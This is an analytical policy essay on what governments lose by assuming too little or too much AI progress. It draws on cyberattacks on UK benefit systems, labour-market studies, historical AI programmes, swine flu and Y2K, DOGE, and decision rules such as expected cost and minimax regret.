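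The government improvised by moving 600 civil servants to the telephone lines, according to Bureau of AI's *UK DWP hack that locked benefits claimants out of online services*. The department said regular payments were going out as normal, but some claimants reported late or missing money. According to Semblen's *UK DWP cyber-attack*, Universal Credit's website returned on 2 December, after six days, while the pension and disability sites were still down. The next day, Peters (2026) reported in *Universal Credit is back online, but the DWP warns of more disruption* that access might come and go at first.

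The department closed the websites itself as a precaution (DWP, 2026), so the outage shows how disruptive a cautious response was and may not show how much damage the attackers did or could have done. Burnham told MPs there was no evidence so far that anyone had taken personal data, although Martin notes that some of the affected systems held it. Nobody has published how the attackers got in, so the attack is not yet evidence that a different assumption about AI would have kept them out.

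The timing of the wider rise in attacks is more informative. In September 2026 software makers were already repairing weaknesses at a record rate, but officials had seen no comparable increase in attacks, as Martin reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026). This was still true on 3 November, and the sharp rise in reports that Burnham described came later that month. A ministry that waited for attacks to increase before starting work would therefore have had a few weeks' notice at most.

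### Whether AI is already displacing workers

Data on jobs are much better than public data on cyberattacks, but economists disagree about how AI has affected employment. The most worrying results concern people looking for their first job. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen studied monthly records covering millions of workers from ADP, a large American payroll company. They ranked occupations by how much of the work AI could do. From late 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, to mid-2025, employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations fell by 13 per cent relative to the least exposed. Older workers in the same occupations saw no such fall. The decline appeared mainly where people use AI to replace a task rather than to help with it.

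We'd expect this pattern if AI were doing junior work, but the study does not prove that it was. It measures which jobs AI could affect but does not observe which employers used it. Interest rates also rose sharply in 2022, and technology companies cut back after hiring heavily in the pandemic. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues adjusted for shocks that affected a whole firm, but that would not remove the effect of a firm deciding, for reasons unrelated to AI, to stop hiring junior programmers and keep its senior ones.

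Guy Lichtinger and Seyed Hosseini tried to observe adoption directly in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (2025). Using CVs and job advertisements from about 285,000 American firms, they counted a firm as an adopter if it had advertised for staff to build generative AI into its work. Junior employment at adopters fell relative to other firms from early 2023, mostly because adopters hired fewer juniors rather than dismissing more. But these firms chose to adopt AI, and they may have been planning to hire fewer juniors anyway.

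*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), a Danish study by Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, found that chatbots had almost no effect on pay or hours. They surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations about their use of chatbots and linked the answers to official records. They then compared how pay and hours changed for users and non-users, and could rule out average effects larger than about 1 per cent. This is stronger evidence on actual use than either American study provides, but it comes from one small country, and the data end in 2024, before AI could carry out long tasks alone. The pay and hours of people in work also reveal little about applicants whom nobody hired.

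None of these studies could randomly assign AI to employers, so none establishes the cause. Their data also do not cover the far more capable models of late 2026. Todd found that AI had not had a large effect on total employment by October 2026. That rules out mass displacement so far, but there could still be fewer openings for beginners, who are a small share of the workforce.

If AI is making first jobs harder to get, the harm from noticing late could last for years. *The Short- and Long-Term Career Effects of Graduating in a Recession* (Philip Oreopoulos, Till von Wachter and Andrew Heisz, 2012) found that Canadian graduates who entered the job market in a typical recession earned about 9 per cent less at first, and that the gap took around ten years to close. Unlike a recession, AI might reduce the number of junior jobs permanently, so recovery could take longer. A government that expected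 this could have retraining and income support ready sooner, although the forecast alone would not replace the lost jobs.

### Growth and services that a slow country goes without

The losses discussed so far come from harm that AI does, but a country can also lose by failing to use it. If AI adds half a percentage point a year to economic growth, and a country starts using it three years after its neighbours, its output will be about 1.5 per cent lower than it could have been. In an economy of £3 trillion, that is £45 billion a year. The half-point is only an illustration, since the effect of AI on growth has been too small to measure with confidence.

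Late adopters also save some money, because they can copy what worked elsewhere, avoid failed products and pay less for the same capability. If they eventually catch up, the annual loss stops, but they never recover the income they missed. The same is true of public services. A hospital that adopts a useful diagnostic tool three years late can then help new patients as well as any other hospital can, but it can't help those whose illness it missed during the delay.

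*Europe and the geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) makes the fullest case that a whole region has underestimated AI. The research organisations RAND and the Centre for Future Generations published it in December 2025 and reissued it in May 2026. It concludes that Europe risks having to choose between depending deeply on foreign AI and declining economically and strategically. It recommends that the president of the European Commission order a report on preparing for AGI, led by somebody with enough authority to bring together the EU's institutions and member states.

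The study's diagnosis rests partly on 2025 estimates of where Europe already stood in AI. Europe had about 5 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, while the United States had roughly 75 per cent. EU start-ups attracted 6 per cent of global venture funding for AI, and the best European models were six to twelve months behind American and Chinese ones.

The consequences of assuming too little progress are projections. Negele and colleagues consider it plausible that AI will match people at most economically useful cognitive work between 2030 and 2040, or even earlier, though they call this range a scenario, not a precise forecast. They also project that such systems would shift economic and military power towards whoever deploys them, and the choice between dependence and decline relies on both projections. Their evidence comes from a narrative review of about 300 English-language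 sources, which they selected using their own criteria for relevance and credibility. Such a review can support a good argument, but it can't establish how likely the outcome is.

The measured gaps do not show that Europe fell behind because it underestimated AI. The study also points to high energy prices and to skilled researchers leaving for richer American companies, and expecting faster progress would not have removed either problem. There is some evidence of a forecasting error, though. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, said in 2025 that when the EU negotiated its current budget, "we thought AI would only approach human reasoning around 2050", and that this was now expected in 2026. The budget runs from 2021 to 2027, so an outdated assumption can affect spending long after officials have changed their minds. The newer expectation could also be wrong, and "approach human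 reasoning" is too vague to check.

Dependence matters more for some uses than others. A hospital or tax office may lose little by using a model that is a year old or foreign. The problem is more serious where a supplier can refuse access. Thesis9 explains that OpenAI offers the version of GPT-6.2 Astra with fewer restrictions on cyber work only to security users it has approved. A European agency therefore needs an American company's permission to search its own networks with that version. Europe has some bargaining power because only the Dutch firm ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, but Negele and colleagues doubt that Europe could easily use this power.

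### Which losses better foresight would prevent

Some of these losses are permanent. In 2025 criminals copied a large amount of personal data from the Legal Aid Agency, which pays for legal help for people who cannot afford it. *Legal Aid Agency Cyber-Security Incident* (Sackman, 2026), a statement to Parliament, reports that in October 2026 the Ministry of Justice was still working out what the criminals had taken, and had found records dating back to 1978. Some of the files contained financial or other sensitive information. No later spending can delete the criminals' copies. The government has not linked this attack to AI, but AI-assisted thefts of the same kind would be just as permanent.

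Interrupted benefit payments are easier to put right. *If you've been affected by the DWP cyber attack*, from the charity Citizens Advice, gives guidance on missing payments and backdating new claims. Back payments do not undo all the harm, since a family that misses its rent may already have borrowed at a high interest rate.

Whether a loss is permanent and whether foresight would have prevented it are separate matters, as the table shows.

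| Loss | Can the country make it good later? | Would it happen even with a correct forecast? |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen personal data | No | Yes, if the ministry leaves known weaknesses open |
| Benefit websites offline | Mostly, within days or weeks | Sometimes, because replacing systems takes years |
| Fewer first jobs | Partly, over a decade or more | Mostly, though help could arrive sooner |
| Growth missed through late adoption | Output can catch up, but the missed income is gone | Partly, because power lines and training take time |
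| Dependence on foreign AI | Slowly and at great expense | Mostly, for countries too small to build frontier models |

The best objection to blaming the forecasts comes from cyber security, where British officials did foresee the danger. In 2022, before ChatGPT existed, the government set its target for repairing known weaknesses, and the Five Eyes gave their warning five months before the ministry attack. Richard Horne, the head of the National Cyber Security Centre, said that organisations had tolerated their weaknesses for too long. His agency blamed "tech on the cheap" in its statement *Cyber chief*.

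 Ministers who already know about a weakness and do not pay to repair it will not necessarily pay because a forecast has changed.

Supporters of a conservative assumption can answer that this is why a government should adopt one formally. A department can respond to a warning by deciding that the repairs can wait, but a planning assumption could require it to budget for them. That is plausible, but the government has already admitted that it cannot meet the 2030 target, which was also a formal commitment. Without money and staff behind it, a planning assumption would probably be no more effective.

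The break-even calculation should therefore count only the loss that earlier action would avoid. A £20 million measure that would prevent a £1 billion loss breaks even at a 2 per cent probability of fast progress. If a third of the loss would happen anyway, as with the ministry that could not have finished before 2030, the avoidable loss is £667 million and the break-even probability rises to 3 per cent. If nine-tenths would happen anyway, it rises to 20 per cent. Nobody outside the investigation can yet estimate that share for the attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, because it depends on how the attackers got in.

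## Estimating the cost of assuming too much progress

A government that overestimates AI progress also pays for its mistake. Part of the cost is the price of measures it turns out not to need, which the break-even calculation already counts as *C*. But some measures also do harm when progress is slow, as a crash programme might by taking engineers away from better work. If *H* is the harm that a measure does in a slow future, and *L* is still the loss it prevents in a fast one, the break-even probability is

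(*C* + *H*) / (*L* + *H*)

The £20 million measure against a £1 billion loss breaks even at a 2 per cent probability of fast progress if it is harmless. If it did £200 million of harm in a slow future, it would break even at about 18 per cent. Critics of planning for fast progress argue that this harm, *H*, is often large, that the probability of fast progress is small, or both.

### AI as a normal technology

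Narayanan and Kapoor set out the most developed version of the case in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They accept that AI methods may improve quickly, but argue that a better method affects the economy only after someone builds a product from it, people adopt the product, and organisations rearrange their work around it. Each stage takes time, however good the method is.

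Their main example is the electrification of factories. Owners who simply replaced a steam engine with an electric one gained little. The large gains came roughly 40 years after the first power station, once owners had redesigned their factories around the production line and changed how they hired and trained people.

Adoption is slower still where mistakes are dangerous. Epic, an American maker of hospital software, sold a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it partly detected diagnoses doctors had already made.

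In a July 2026 lecture, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan suggested that organisations may also have good reasons to be slow. Over about two years, models from three leading companies became far more accurate on his team's tests, but their reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. A model that is right 70 per cent of the time is useful if it always succeeds on the same 70 per cent of tasks, but if it might fail on any task without warning, somebody has to check all its work.

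Events in 2026 fit the economic half of this view better than the half about AI's abilities. By October, AI had still not had a large effect on GDP or employment. But in 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor also predicted that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The forecasting prediction looks weaker now that AI agents have probably matched skilled forecasters. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. This does not refute Narayanan and Kapoor, who had already objected to donation tests because people often give to charity willingly. Still, the advantage is larger than one would expect if, as they had argued, people were already near the limit of what persuasion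 can do.

Narayanan also said in the lecture that language models seemed "nowhere close" to the Eureka moments behind great scientific discoveries, a remark that has held up less well. Four months later Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and the company's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, noted that a week before the proof, forecasters had expected it in 2035, according to Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

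Narayanan has a partial answer, because he also said that AI would keep improving at tasks whose results are easy to verify, and a computer can check a proof. Yudkowsky finds the proof alarming for the same reason. He thinks the methods behind it should work on anything that can be tested, including making better AI.

Narayanan says his framework holds "unless and until" a discontinuity arrives, for instance because AI begins to improve itself. A government therefore can't use the framework to rule out a discontinuity, which is the main event a conservative assumption is meant to cover. He argues that even self-improving AI would not suddenly put everyone out of work, since clinical trials, regulation and organisational change happen outside the laboratory. This argument is strong for employment and tax revenue.

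The argument that slow adoption will delay AI's effects is much weaker for attacks. The journalist Derek Thompson raised this problem in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), accepting the argument about jobs but not the one about safety. In their reply, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan agreed that an attacker need not wait for organisations to adopt anything. They rely instead on defenders having the same tools. For years, automated programs have found software flaws on a scale that no person could match, and because anyone could use them, they came to be used mainly to repair software. Kapoor and Narayanan grant that AI may upset this balance for a time, leaving schools, hospitals and small public bodies at real risk.

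That is an argument for preparing, which Narayanan and Kapoor support. They recommend early-warning systems, compulsory reporting of AI failures, more technical expertise in government and better defences, all of which they call no-regret policies. They oppose nonproliferation, their term for attempts to limit who can obtain powerful AI, such as licensing developers or banning open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

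A government setting policy on open-weight models has to choose an assumption about AI. If AI is a normal technology, releasing models openly helps defenders and stops a few companies from dominating. If AI might soon become too powerful to control, an open release is dangerous and irreversible. Narayanan and Kapoor would promote openness cautiously and be ready to change course. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a reply on the LessWrong forum, objects to the reasoning behind this advice because AI's effects may be gradual at first and still end up unlike those of earlier technologies.

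### Racing towards AGI

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist and former Pentagon official, and Lauren Kahn, a researcher at Georgetown University, argued in *The Cost of the AGI Delusion* (Foreign Affairs, 2025) that the United States was treating AI as a race to a finish line that nobody could define. They also doubted that the winner would get all the benefits. A German engineer invented the modern combustion engine in 1876, but companies around the world made money from cars, and Ford dominated the early market through better production.

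They feared that a rush to build AGI would hold back the use of existing AI. They noted that China was aiming for widespread adoption in particular industries by 2027. They wanted the US government to train its officials, modernise its computers and spend billions of dollars on procurement. Otherwise America might build the world's best models and still fall behind countries that made better use of theirs.

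Their technical evidence is out of date. They wrote that the best models still reasoned shallowly, as in 2022, and that GPT-5 looked like a normal advance. GPT-5 had a time horizon of a little over two hours, while GPT-6 Astra's is about a working week. Their argument about adoption still holds because it never depended on the models being weak. If anything, the better the models are, the more an office loses by going without them.

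The best reply is that a government that expects fast progress need not race. It could spend the money on cyber defence instead. Horowitz and Kahn themselves say that officials should keep thinking about AGI, and that investment in research and electricity would serve both aims. Their objection therefore counts against crash programmes to be first but has little force against preparation.

Warnings may also encourage the race they are meant to prevent. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues that people who wanted to slow AI down by declaring AGI imminent have only accelerated it. Their influence would be hard to separate from that of commercial competition. Some preparations, such as repairing a department's computers, don't require a government to announce that superintelligence is near.

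### Companies that supply both the forecast and the product

The AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the large technology companies, argued in 2025 that these companies gain from talk of AGI. They need huge investments in computing power and can attract them by saying that AGI is close. The institute called AGI "the argument to end all other arguments" because people can use it to justify almost any expense or harm. For example, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt defended the climate harm from data centres by saying that AI had the best chance of solving climate change.

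Others have made the charge more specific. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how, before the American government had settled its policy in 2025, the chief executive of Scale AI took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling President Trump that America must win "the AI War". *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* (Lindsay, 2025) adds that defence contractors gain from stories about Chinese superintelligence, and that established AI companies gain from safety rules that are harder for small rivals to meet.

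A forecast can be right even if the forecaster stands to gain from it. In Todd's comparison, the leaders of AI companies were only slightly too optimistic, while superforecasters, who had nothing to sell, were among the least accurate. Still, a ministry that gets both its forecasts and its software from the same company cannot tell when the company is exaggerating. The state should therefore test models itself and pay for independent forecasts. Both are forms of preparation, so the objection applies only to preparation that relies on a supplier's claims.

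In November 2025, more than 70 scientists asked von der Leyen in an open letter to withdraw her statement that AI would approach human reasoning in 2026. According to the letter, a request for documents had shown that the Commission relied partly on statements by the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Nvidia, which the scientists called marketing.

The prediction was too vague for the results of 2026 to settle who was right. The Riemann proof looks like reasoning well beyond most people's, but the best models still failed to meet Epoch's standard for its own office work. The complaint about sources is valid either way. The Commission could have cited surveys or forecasting models with published methods. Those mostly gave later dates and wide ranges, which would have been less striking in a speech but easier to defend.

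AI Now also argues that AGI gives governments an excuse to neglect the effects of AI already in use. Sinha (2026) made the same complaint in September in *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?*, after a month in which, in Sinha's view, fears about safety had "completely hijacked" the debate. Parliamentary time is limited, so a bill about future systems can displace one about deepfakes. But measures against future risks often reduce present harms too. Better defences for the benefits system, for example, would protect claimants from criminals now as well as from future AI. Governments can also doubt that progress will be fast and still act on present harms. A review on the legal website Jotwell points out that Narayanan and Kapoor's case against drastic intervention does not extend to laws on misinformation, deepfakes or lost jobs.

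### Money spent on an earlier wave of AI

Governments have misjudged AI in both directions before. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill reviewed AI research for Britain's Science Research Council. He found that the field had delivered much less than researchers had promised, and that programs that worked on small puzzles failed on realistic problems because the number of possibilities to search grew explosively. Most British universities then lost their public funding for AI, although a few centres, including Edinburgh, continued.

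Nine years later Japan announced a ten-year project to build a "fifth generation" of computers that could reason, and Western governments feared that Japan would take over the computer industry. The table shows what three governments spent.

| Programme | Cost | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Japan's Fifth Generation project, 1982–92 | More than $400 million | Working machines that few customers wanted; the government gave the software away |
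| Britain's Alvey Programme, from 1983 | £350 million, of which £200 million was public money | Good research and more cooperation between firms and universities, but little gain in competitiveness |
| America's Strategic Computing Initiative, from 1983 | About $1 billion | Missed its main goals, though it paid for early work on speech recognition and self-driving vehicles |

AI Now uses the American programme as a warning and says everyone now considers it a failure. That judgement is a little harsh given the research the programme supported, but none of the three governments got the industry it had paid for.

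Japan's mistake was only partly about speed. Its engineers bet on specialised machines for logical reasoning, but cheap general-purpose computers improved so quickly that customers didn't need the specialised ones. Today's AI grew mostly out of neural networks, which were not the project's main focus. A government that had correctly foreseen rapid progress in computing could still have made the same bet. The risk of choosing the wrong approach is a serious objection to large programmes tied to a single one, and it would apply even if fast progress were certain.

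The British cuts did harm too, though it is much harder to measure. The accounts show the money saved, but not the discoveries and companies that Britain missed, which nobody can count. Alvey's managers had to rebuild a research field that the state had let shrink a decade earlier. Lighthill's 1973 description of AI was largely fair, but a technology's weakness is not enough reason for a country to stop training people in it.

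A recent reversal was similar but much faster. In August 2024 the new British government shelved £1.3 billion of computing projects, including an £800 million supercomputer in Edinburgh. In June 2025 it promised up to £750 million for an Edinburgh supercomputer after all. A steadier commitment might have been cheaper than either extreme.

A government loses less on unneeded infrastructure if somebody else can use it. Lindsay cites a forecast that American investment in data centres will reach $3 trillion by 2029, and points to the exorbitant cost of replacing their equipment. AI chips may be out of date within several years, but a power line lasts for decades and can supply a factory or a housing estate if the data centre closes. During the telecoms boom of the late 1990s, companies laid far more optical fibre than customers needed. Many investors lost their money, but the cables later carried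 cheap broadband. If a government guarantees such an investment, taxpayers bear the loss. Ministers should therefore be much more willing to strengthen the grid early than to buy chips early.

### Preparing for a danger that turns out small

In July 2009 British officials were planning for a swine flu pandemic that might kill up to 65,000 people, which they called a reasonable worst case. They lowered the figure to 19,000 in September and 1,000 in October. An official review eventually counted 457 deaths.

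By then the British government had contracts for enough vaccine to give everyone two doses, but most people needed only one dose and many didn't want to be vaccinated. Britain vaccinated roughly 6 million people. It could cancel its order with one manufacturer, Baxter, because the contract had a break clause. The contract with GlaxoSmithKline had no such clause, and Britain still took about 35 million doses after negotiating a reduction. France ordered 94 million doses, cancelled 50 million and vaccinated fewer than 6 million people.

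Deirdre Hine's official review put the total British cost of preparing and responding at about £1.2 billion, but judged the response proportionate given what ministers knew at the time. That seems fair for the decision to order vaccine, but omitting a break clause was a mistake that uncertainty about the virus does not excuse. A government buying computing power or emergency services for AI can ask for the right to cancel.

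The pandemic also damaged trust. In 2010 the BMJ and the Bureau of Investigative Journalism reported that scientists advising the World Health Organization (WHO) on pandemic flu had done paid work for companies that stood to gain from the advice. A later review found no evidence that commercial interests had influenced the WHO's decisions, but criticised its lack of openness. Governments that take advice from AI companies could face the same suspicion, and a false alarm would make it worse. It is hard to show how much the episode weakened the response to later warnings. Britain kept preparing for influenza, though its plan later failed against COVID-19.

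The Year 2000 problem is harder to judge because very little went wrong. Many programs stored only the last two digits of the year and might have read 2000 as 1900. The research firm Gartner estimated that the world would spend between $300 billion and $600 billion on repairs. After 1 January 2000, some people concluded that the repairs had worked and others that the danger had been imaginary.

The Australian economist John Quiggin made the better-argued case that Y2K spending was wasteful. Countries, small businesses and schools that had done little to prepare suffered few failures, so he thought it would often have been cheaper to fix systems as they broke. Defenders of the spending answered that engineers had found and corrected real faults, and that countries which had done little relied less on computers and benefited from software that others had already repaired. Engineers missed a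 fault in a Sheffield hospital computer, which miscalculated the ages of pregnant women and gave more than 150 of them wrong estimates of their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome.

Both sides can be partly right. Checking banks, power stations and hospitals in advance was probably worth the money, because a single failure there could do great damage. The same is probably not true of checking every school computer. The dispute is a reason not to apply the same precaution everywhere.

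The Year 2000 problem also had a fixed date, after which everybody could stop preparing. Fast AI progress has no such date, so officials who expect it can always say it is still coming.

### Rules and powers that are hard to withdraw

A rule written too early may describe AI badly. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of labelling a whole field, such as insurance or benefits, "high-risk". In the same office, AI might decide who receives money or merely convert scanned letters into text, and the rule would burden both uses. The European Union had a similar problem with its AI Act, which the Commission proposed in 2021, before ChatGPT. Legislators later had to add rules for general-purpose models. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules by up to 16 months, partly because the technical standards were not ready.

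Waiting for certainty isn't a solution either, because ordinary legislation takes so long. Transparency laws of the kind Amodei's company backed avoid the problem because they don't require detailed product categories. The objection is strongest against detailed rules for particular uses.

Kapoor and Narayanan worry more about governments using extraordinary powers than about administrative burdens. They call an intervention extraordinary to the extent that it acts before any harm has appeared, restricts people who did not cause the harm, or bypasses ordinary lawmaking. In the 1990s the American government restricted exports of encryption software, proposed compulsory back doors, and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released an encryption program. Court rulings and executive decisions eventually removed these restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking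 and shopping.

The example shows that governments can give up such powers, though only after years of dispute. Kapoor and Narayanan expect giving up powers over AI to be harder, because each new digital technology could bring a similar demand and the powers would become permanent. They also think that restricting models would gain only a few months before comparable open-weight ones appeared. That is too short to replace a ministry's computers but long enough to repair the most urgent flaws, and they acknowledge that testing before release could give defenders more time.

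Parliament can limit emergency powers by giving them an expiry date, as it did with most of the temporary powers in the Coronavirus Act, which lapsed after two years. This is a reasonable safeguard, but it is weaker for AI, because ministers have a reason to keep asking for renewal when an emergency has no clear end.

### Cutting staff because AI will replace them

Overconfidence about AI can also weaken a government directly. In January 2025 President Trump created the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), with Elon Musk as its leading figure, to cut federal spending and staff. In *Should AGI-preppers embrace DOGE?*, the political scientist Henry Farrell recalls telling somebody close to DOGE that destroying the government's ability to make decisions would harm America. The person replied that this didn't matter, because AGI would arrive by late 2026.

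In 2025, Farrell claimed that belief in AGI was "plausibly" among the justifications for DOGE. He returned to the claim in 2026 in *How AI Madness Helped Fuel DOGE*, where he discussed *AI as Social Technology*, a paper he wrote with the statistician Cosma Shalizi. He argues there that accounts centred on AGI treat bureaucracy as centralised coordination. Somebody who thinks of government that way might expect a clever enough machine to take it over.

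One conversation with an unnamed person is weak evidence of why DOGE acted. Its supporters also wanted a smaller state and distrusted the civil service, and they might have made the same cuts without AI. The damage is better documented. More than 300,000 people left the federal workforce in 2025, many by resigning or retiring, and the government closed 18F, a team of software specialists who helped other agencies build digital services. As of late 2026, no AI system can run a department.

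Supporters of a conservative assumption can fairly say that DOGE did the opposite of what they propose. An engineer who errs on the side of safety keeps the old bridge open until the new one has carried traffic. Similarly, a cautious government would assume fast progress when it buys protection, but slow progress when it budgets for savings from AI. This is a serious objection to any plan that spends those savings in advance.

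Schneier on Security's *DOGE’s Flops Shouldn’t Spell Doom for AI in Government* argues that DOGE also politicised AI, and cites surveys suggesting that the American left is now more resistant to it than the right. A later government may find it harder to introduce even useful AI systems.

### The fall in AI shares

The Nasdaq Composite, an American share index with many technology companies, fell 5.5 per cent on 5 November 2026, to about 12 per cent below its October record, according to *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (The Next Web, 2026). An index of chip makers' shares fell further, losing a quarter of its value over October and November, according to *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (24/7 Wall St., 2026).

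Critics had been expecting something like the November fall in tech stocks. Lindsay wrote in 2025 that a financial crisis caused by a rapid retreat from AI could be worse for global security than any intelligence explosion. But a fall in share prices is poor evidence that AI has stopped improving. *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (Reuters, 2026) attributed the fall to worries about financing, returns on AI spending, and whether the Democrats' midterm victory would slow the building of data centres. None of these worries was about what the models can do, and Alpöge released his proof of the Riemann hypothesis fifteen days later.

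Share prices reflect expected profits, which can fall while AI capability rises, for instance if competitors offer equally good models for less. In February, Evans (2026) described investors selling shares in software and property services companies because they feared that AI would disrupt those businesses, while also worrying that investment in AI would not pay off. In the dot-com crash, the Nasdaq lost more than three-quarters of its value between 2000 and 2002, while internet use kept growing each year.

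A long fall would matter more, because AI progress depends on computing power, which depends on investment. If companies could no longer raise money for data centres, forecasters would have a good reason to expect slower progress. Two bad months don't yet justify that expectation, but they are a better argument against basing a budget on tax revenue from AI companies or lending those companies public money.

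### Objections to preparing at all

Most of these costs come from particular measures, and a government can avoid many of them by choosing or designing its measures better. But if fast progress were practically impossible, every measure that helps only in a fast future would be a waste. Lindsay comes close to ruling out fast progress, putting the chance of AGI in 2027, 2030 or 2041 at "approximately zero". He argues that computers do not care about anything, and so cannot supply the judgement on which war and politics depend.

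But Lindsay defines AGI as one system that exceeds people in every kind of thinking, and the dangers that governments worry about require much less capable AI. The models that broke into the AI Security Institute's hardest test network did not need to care about anything. Even if he is right about AGI, the probability of rapid progress in cyberattacks is well above zero.

A narrower objection is that AGI will come later than governments expect. An article in Lawfare compares alarm about AGI to the anti-communist scares of the Cold War and argues that even a decade's delay would change which policies make sense. This is true of preparations that lose their value over time. Equipment bought in 2027 would be obsolete by 2037, and staff hired for an emergency would have left, but a stronger grid or a habit of reporting incidents would still be useful.

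Narayanan and Kapoor object to the calculation itself. Insurers can estimate the chance of a car accident from millions of earlier accidents, and poker players can work out the odds from the rules. Neither method works for the risks of advanced AI, so the probabilities are personal judgements, which often differ by a factor of ten or more. They say that nobody can reliably measure the benefits lost by restricting AI either.

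The break-even method avoids part of the first problem, because people who disagree widely about the probability may still agree that it is above a low threshold. The method doesn't help when nobody can estimate *H*, which is often the case for restrictions on who may build or release a model. The objection therefore applies most to coercive measures and very little to repairing known weaknesses.

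*Radical Optionality*, a proposal for building government capacity while keeping options open, starts from this uncertainty. It assumes only that AI might transform society within ten years, that nobody knows what form this would take, that governments will have to oversee it to some degree, and that they need to build institutions able to do so. Narayanan and Kapoor reject drastic intervention, but they too want more technical expertise in government. The harder disagreement is over whether a government should also have the power to stop a company from releasing a model that has not yet done any harm.

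## Choosing the assumption to plan on

Two governments can accept the same forecasts and cost estimates and still make different plans, because they also have to decide how much risk to accept. They can compare expected costs, minimise the largest regret, prepare for a reasonable worst case, or look for a plan that works tolerably well in many futures. These methods need different information and can lead to different plans.

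An invented example shows where they differ. Suppose that AI progress over the next ten years turns out to be either slow or fast. Slow progress does no damage, while fast progress costs an unprepared state £60 billion. Light preparation costs £2 billion and halves the damage. Heavy preparation costs £40 billion and cuts it by 80 per cent. The state pays for its preparation whichever future arrives, so its total costs are:

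| Preparation | Slow progress (£bn) | Fast progress (£bn) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 60 |
| Light | 2 | 2 + 30 = 32 |
| Heavy | 40 | 40 + 12 = 52 |

### Comparing expected costs

An option's expected cost is the average of its costs in each future, weighted by the probability of that future. If *p* is the probability of fast progress, the expected costs in billions of pounds are 60*p* for no preparation, 2 + 30*p* for light preparation and 40 + 12*p* for heavy preparation.

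Light preparation is cheaper than none when the probability of fast progress is above 6.7 per cent, and heavy preparation is cheaper than none when it is above 83 per cent. But heavy preparation is not cheaper than light even if fast progress is certain, because it costs £38 billion more and prevents only £18 billion more damage. A minister who thought fast progress 90 per cent likely and compared heavy preparation only with doing nothing would approve it, although its expected cost is £22 billion higher than that of light preparation. Officials should therefore compare each measure with the next cheapest one as well as with doing nothing.

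This method requires a probability, which officials may be reluctant to give when there is no record of similar events. Leonard Savage (1972) argued in *The Foundations of Statistics* that a probability can be personal and need not come from such a record. Anyone who ranks their options consistently, and who ignores futures in which the options would turn out the same when comparing them, behaves as if they had assigned a probability to each future. In the example, a minister who refuses light preparation behaves as if fast progress were less than 6.7 per cent likely. It may be easier to ask the minister whether they believe that than to ask for a number.

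### Minimising the largest regret

Savage also admitted that people may not know their own minds well enough to rely on a personal probability. The minimax regret rule doesn't require one. An option's regret in a given future is how much worse it does than the best option for that future, and a state following the rule chooses the option whose largest regret is smallest.

| Preparation | Regret if slow (£bn) | Regret if fast (£bn) | Largest regret (£bn) |
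|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 28 | 28 |
| Light | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Heavy | 40 | 20 | 40 |

The state would choose light preparation, which it could regret by at most £2 billion.

Savage wrote about such rules in *The Theory of Statistical Decision* (1951), building on work by the statistician Abraham Wald. Wald's version minimised the largest loss instead of the largest regret, and Savage used the example of a ladder that might be defective to show why that was a mistake. Replacing the ladder is a loss of 1 unit, using it is a gain of 1 if it is sound, and an injury is a loss of 10. A person who considers only the worst outcome will replace the ladder however well it does in tests, because the tests might be wrong. Similarly, a state that considered only the worst future would keep preparing for fast AI progress whatever evidence arrived. Minimising the largest regret avoids this problem by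 also counting what the person loses by throwing away a good ladder.

The weakness of minimax regret is that it ignores probabilities even when people have good reason to be confident. With two options and two futures, it gives the same answer as assuming that both futures are equally likely. Savage's example was an even-money bet that petrol engines in American cars would be obsolete by 1970. The rule would have a person toss a coin to decide whether to accept, though almost anyone in 1954 would have bet against it. He thought the rule acceptable only as a rule of thumb, when the largest regret is small compared with what the alternatives put at risk. Light preparation is such a case, since its largest regret is £2 billion, while the alternatives put £28 billion and £40 billion at risk. By 1971 he was listing minimax rules among the "ill-founded" devices of statistics.

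He also adapted the rule for groups whose members share the same goals but disagree about probabilities, such as a jury. Suppose one minister in the example thinks fast progress is 2 per cent likely and another thinks it is 40 per cent likely. The first would prefer to do nothing and expects light preparation to waste £1.4 billion. The second expects doing nothing to waste £10 billion. Under the group rule they choose light preparation, because neither thinks it is a large mistake. Savage called this rule "flagrantly undemocratic", since an opinion has the same influence whether one member holds it or ninety-nine do. Members can also get their way by exaggerating.

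### When the loss is ten times larger

Now suppose that fast progress would cost an unprepared state £600 billion, and that nothing else in the example changes.

| Preparation | Cost if slow (£bn) | Cost if fast (£bn) | Regret if slow (£bn) | Regret if fast (£bn) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 600 | 0 | 440 |
| Light | 2 | 302 | 2 | 142 |
| Heavy | 40 | 160 | 40 | 0 |

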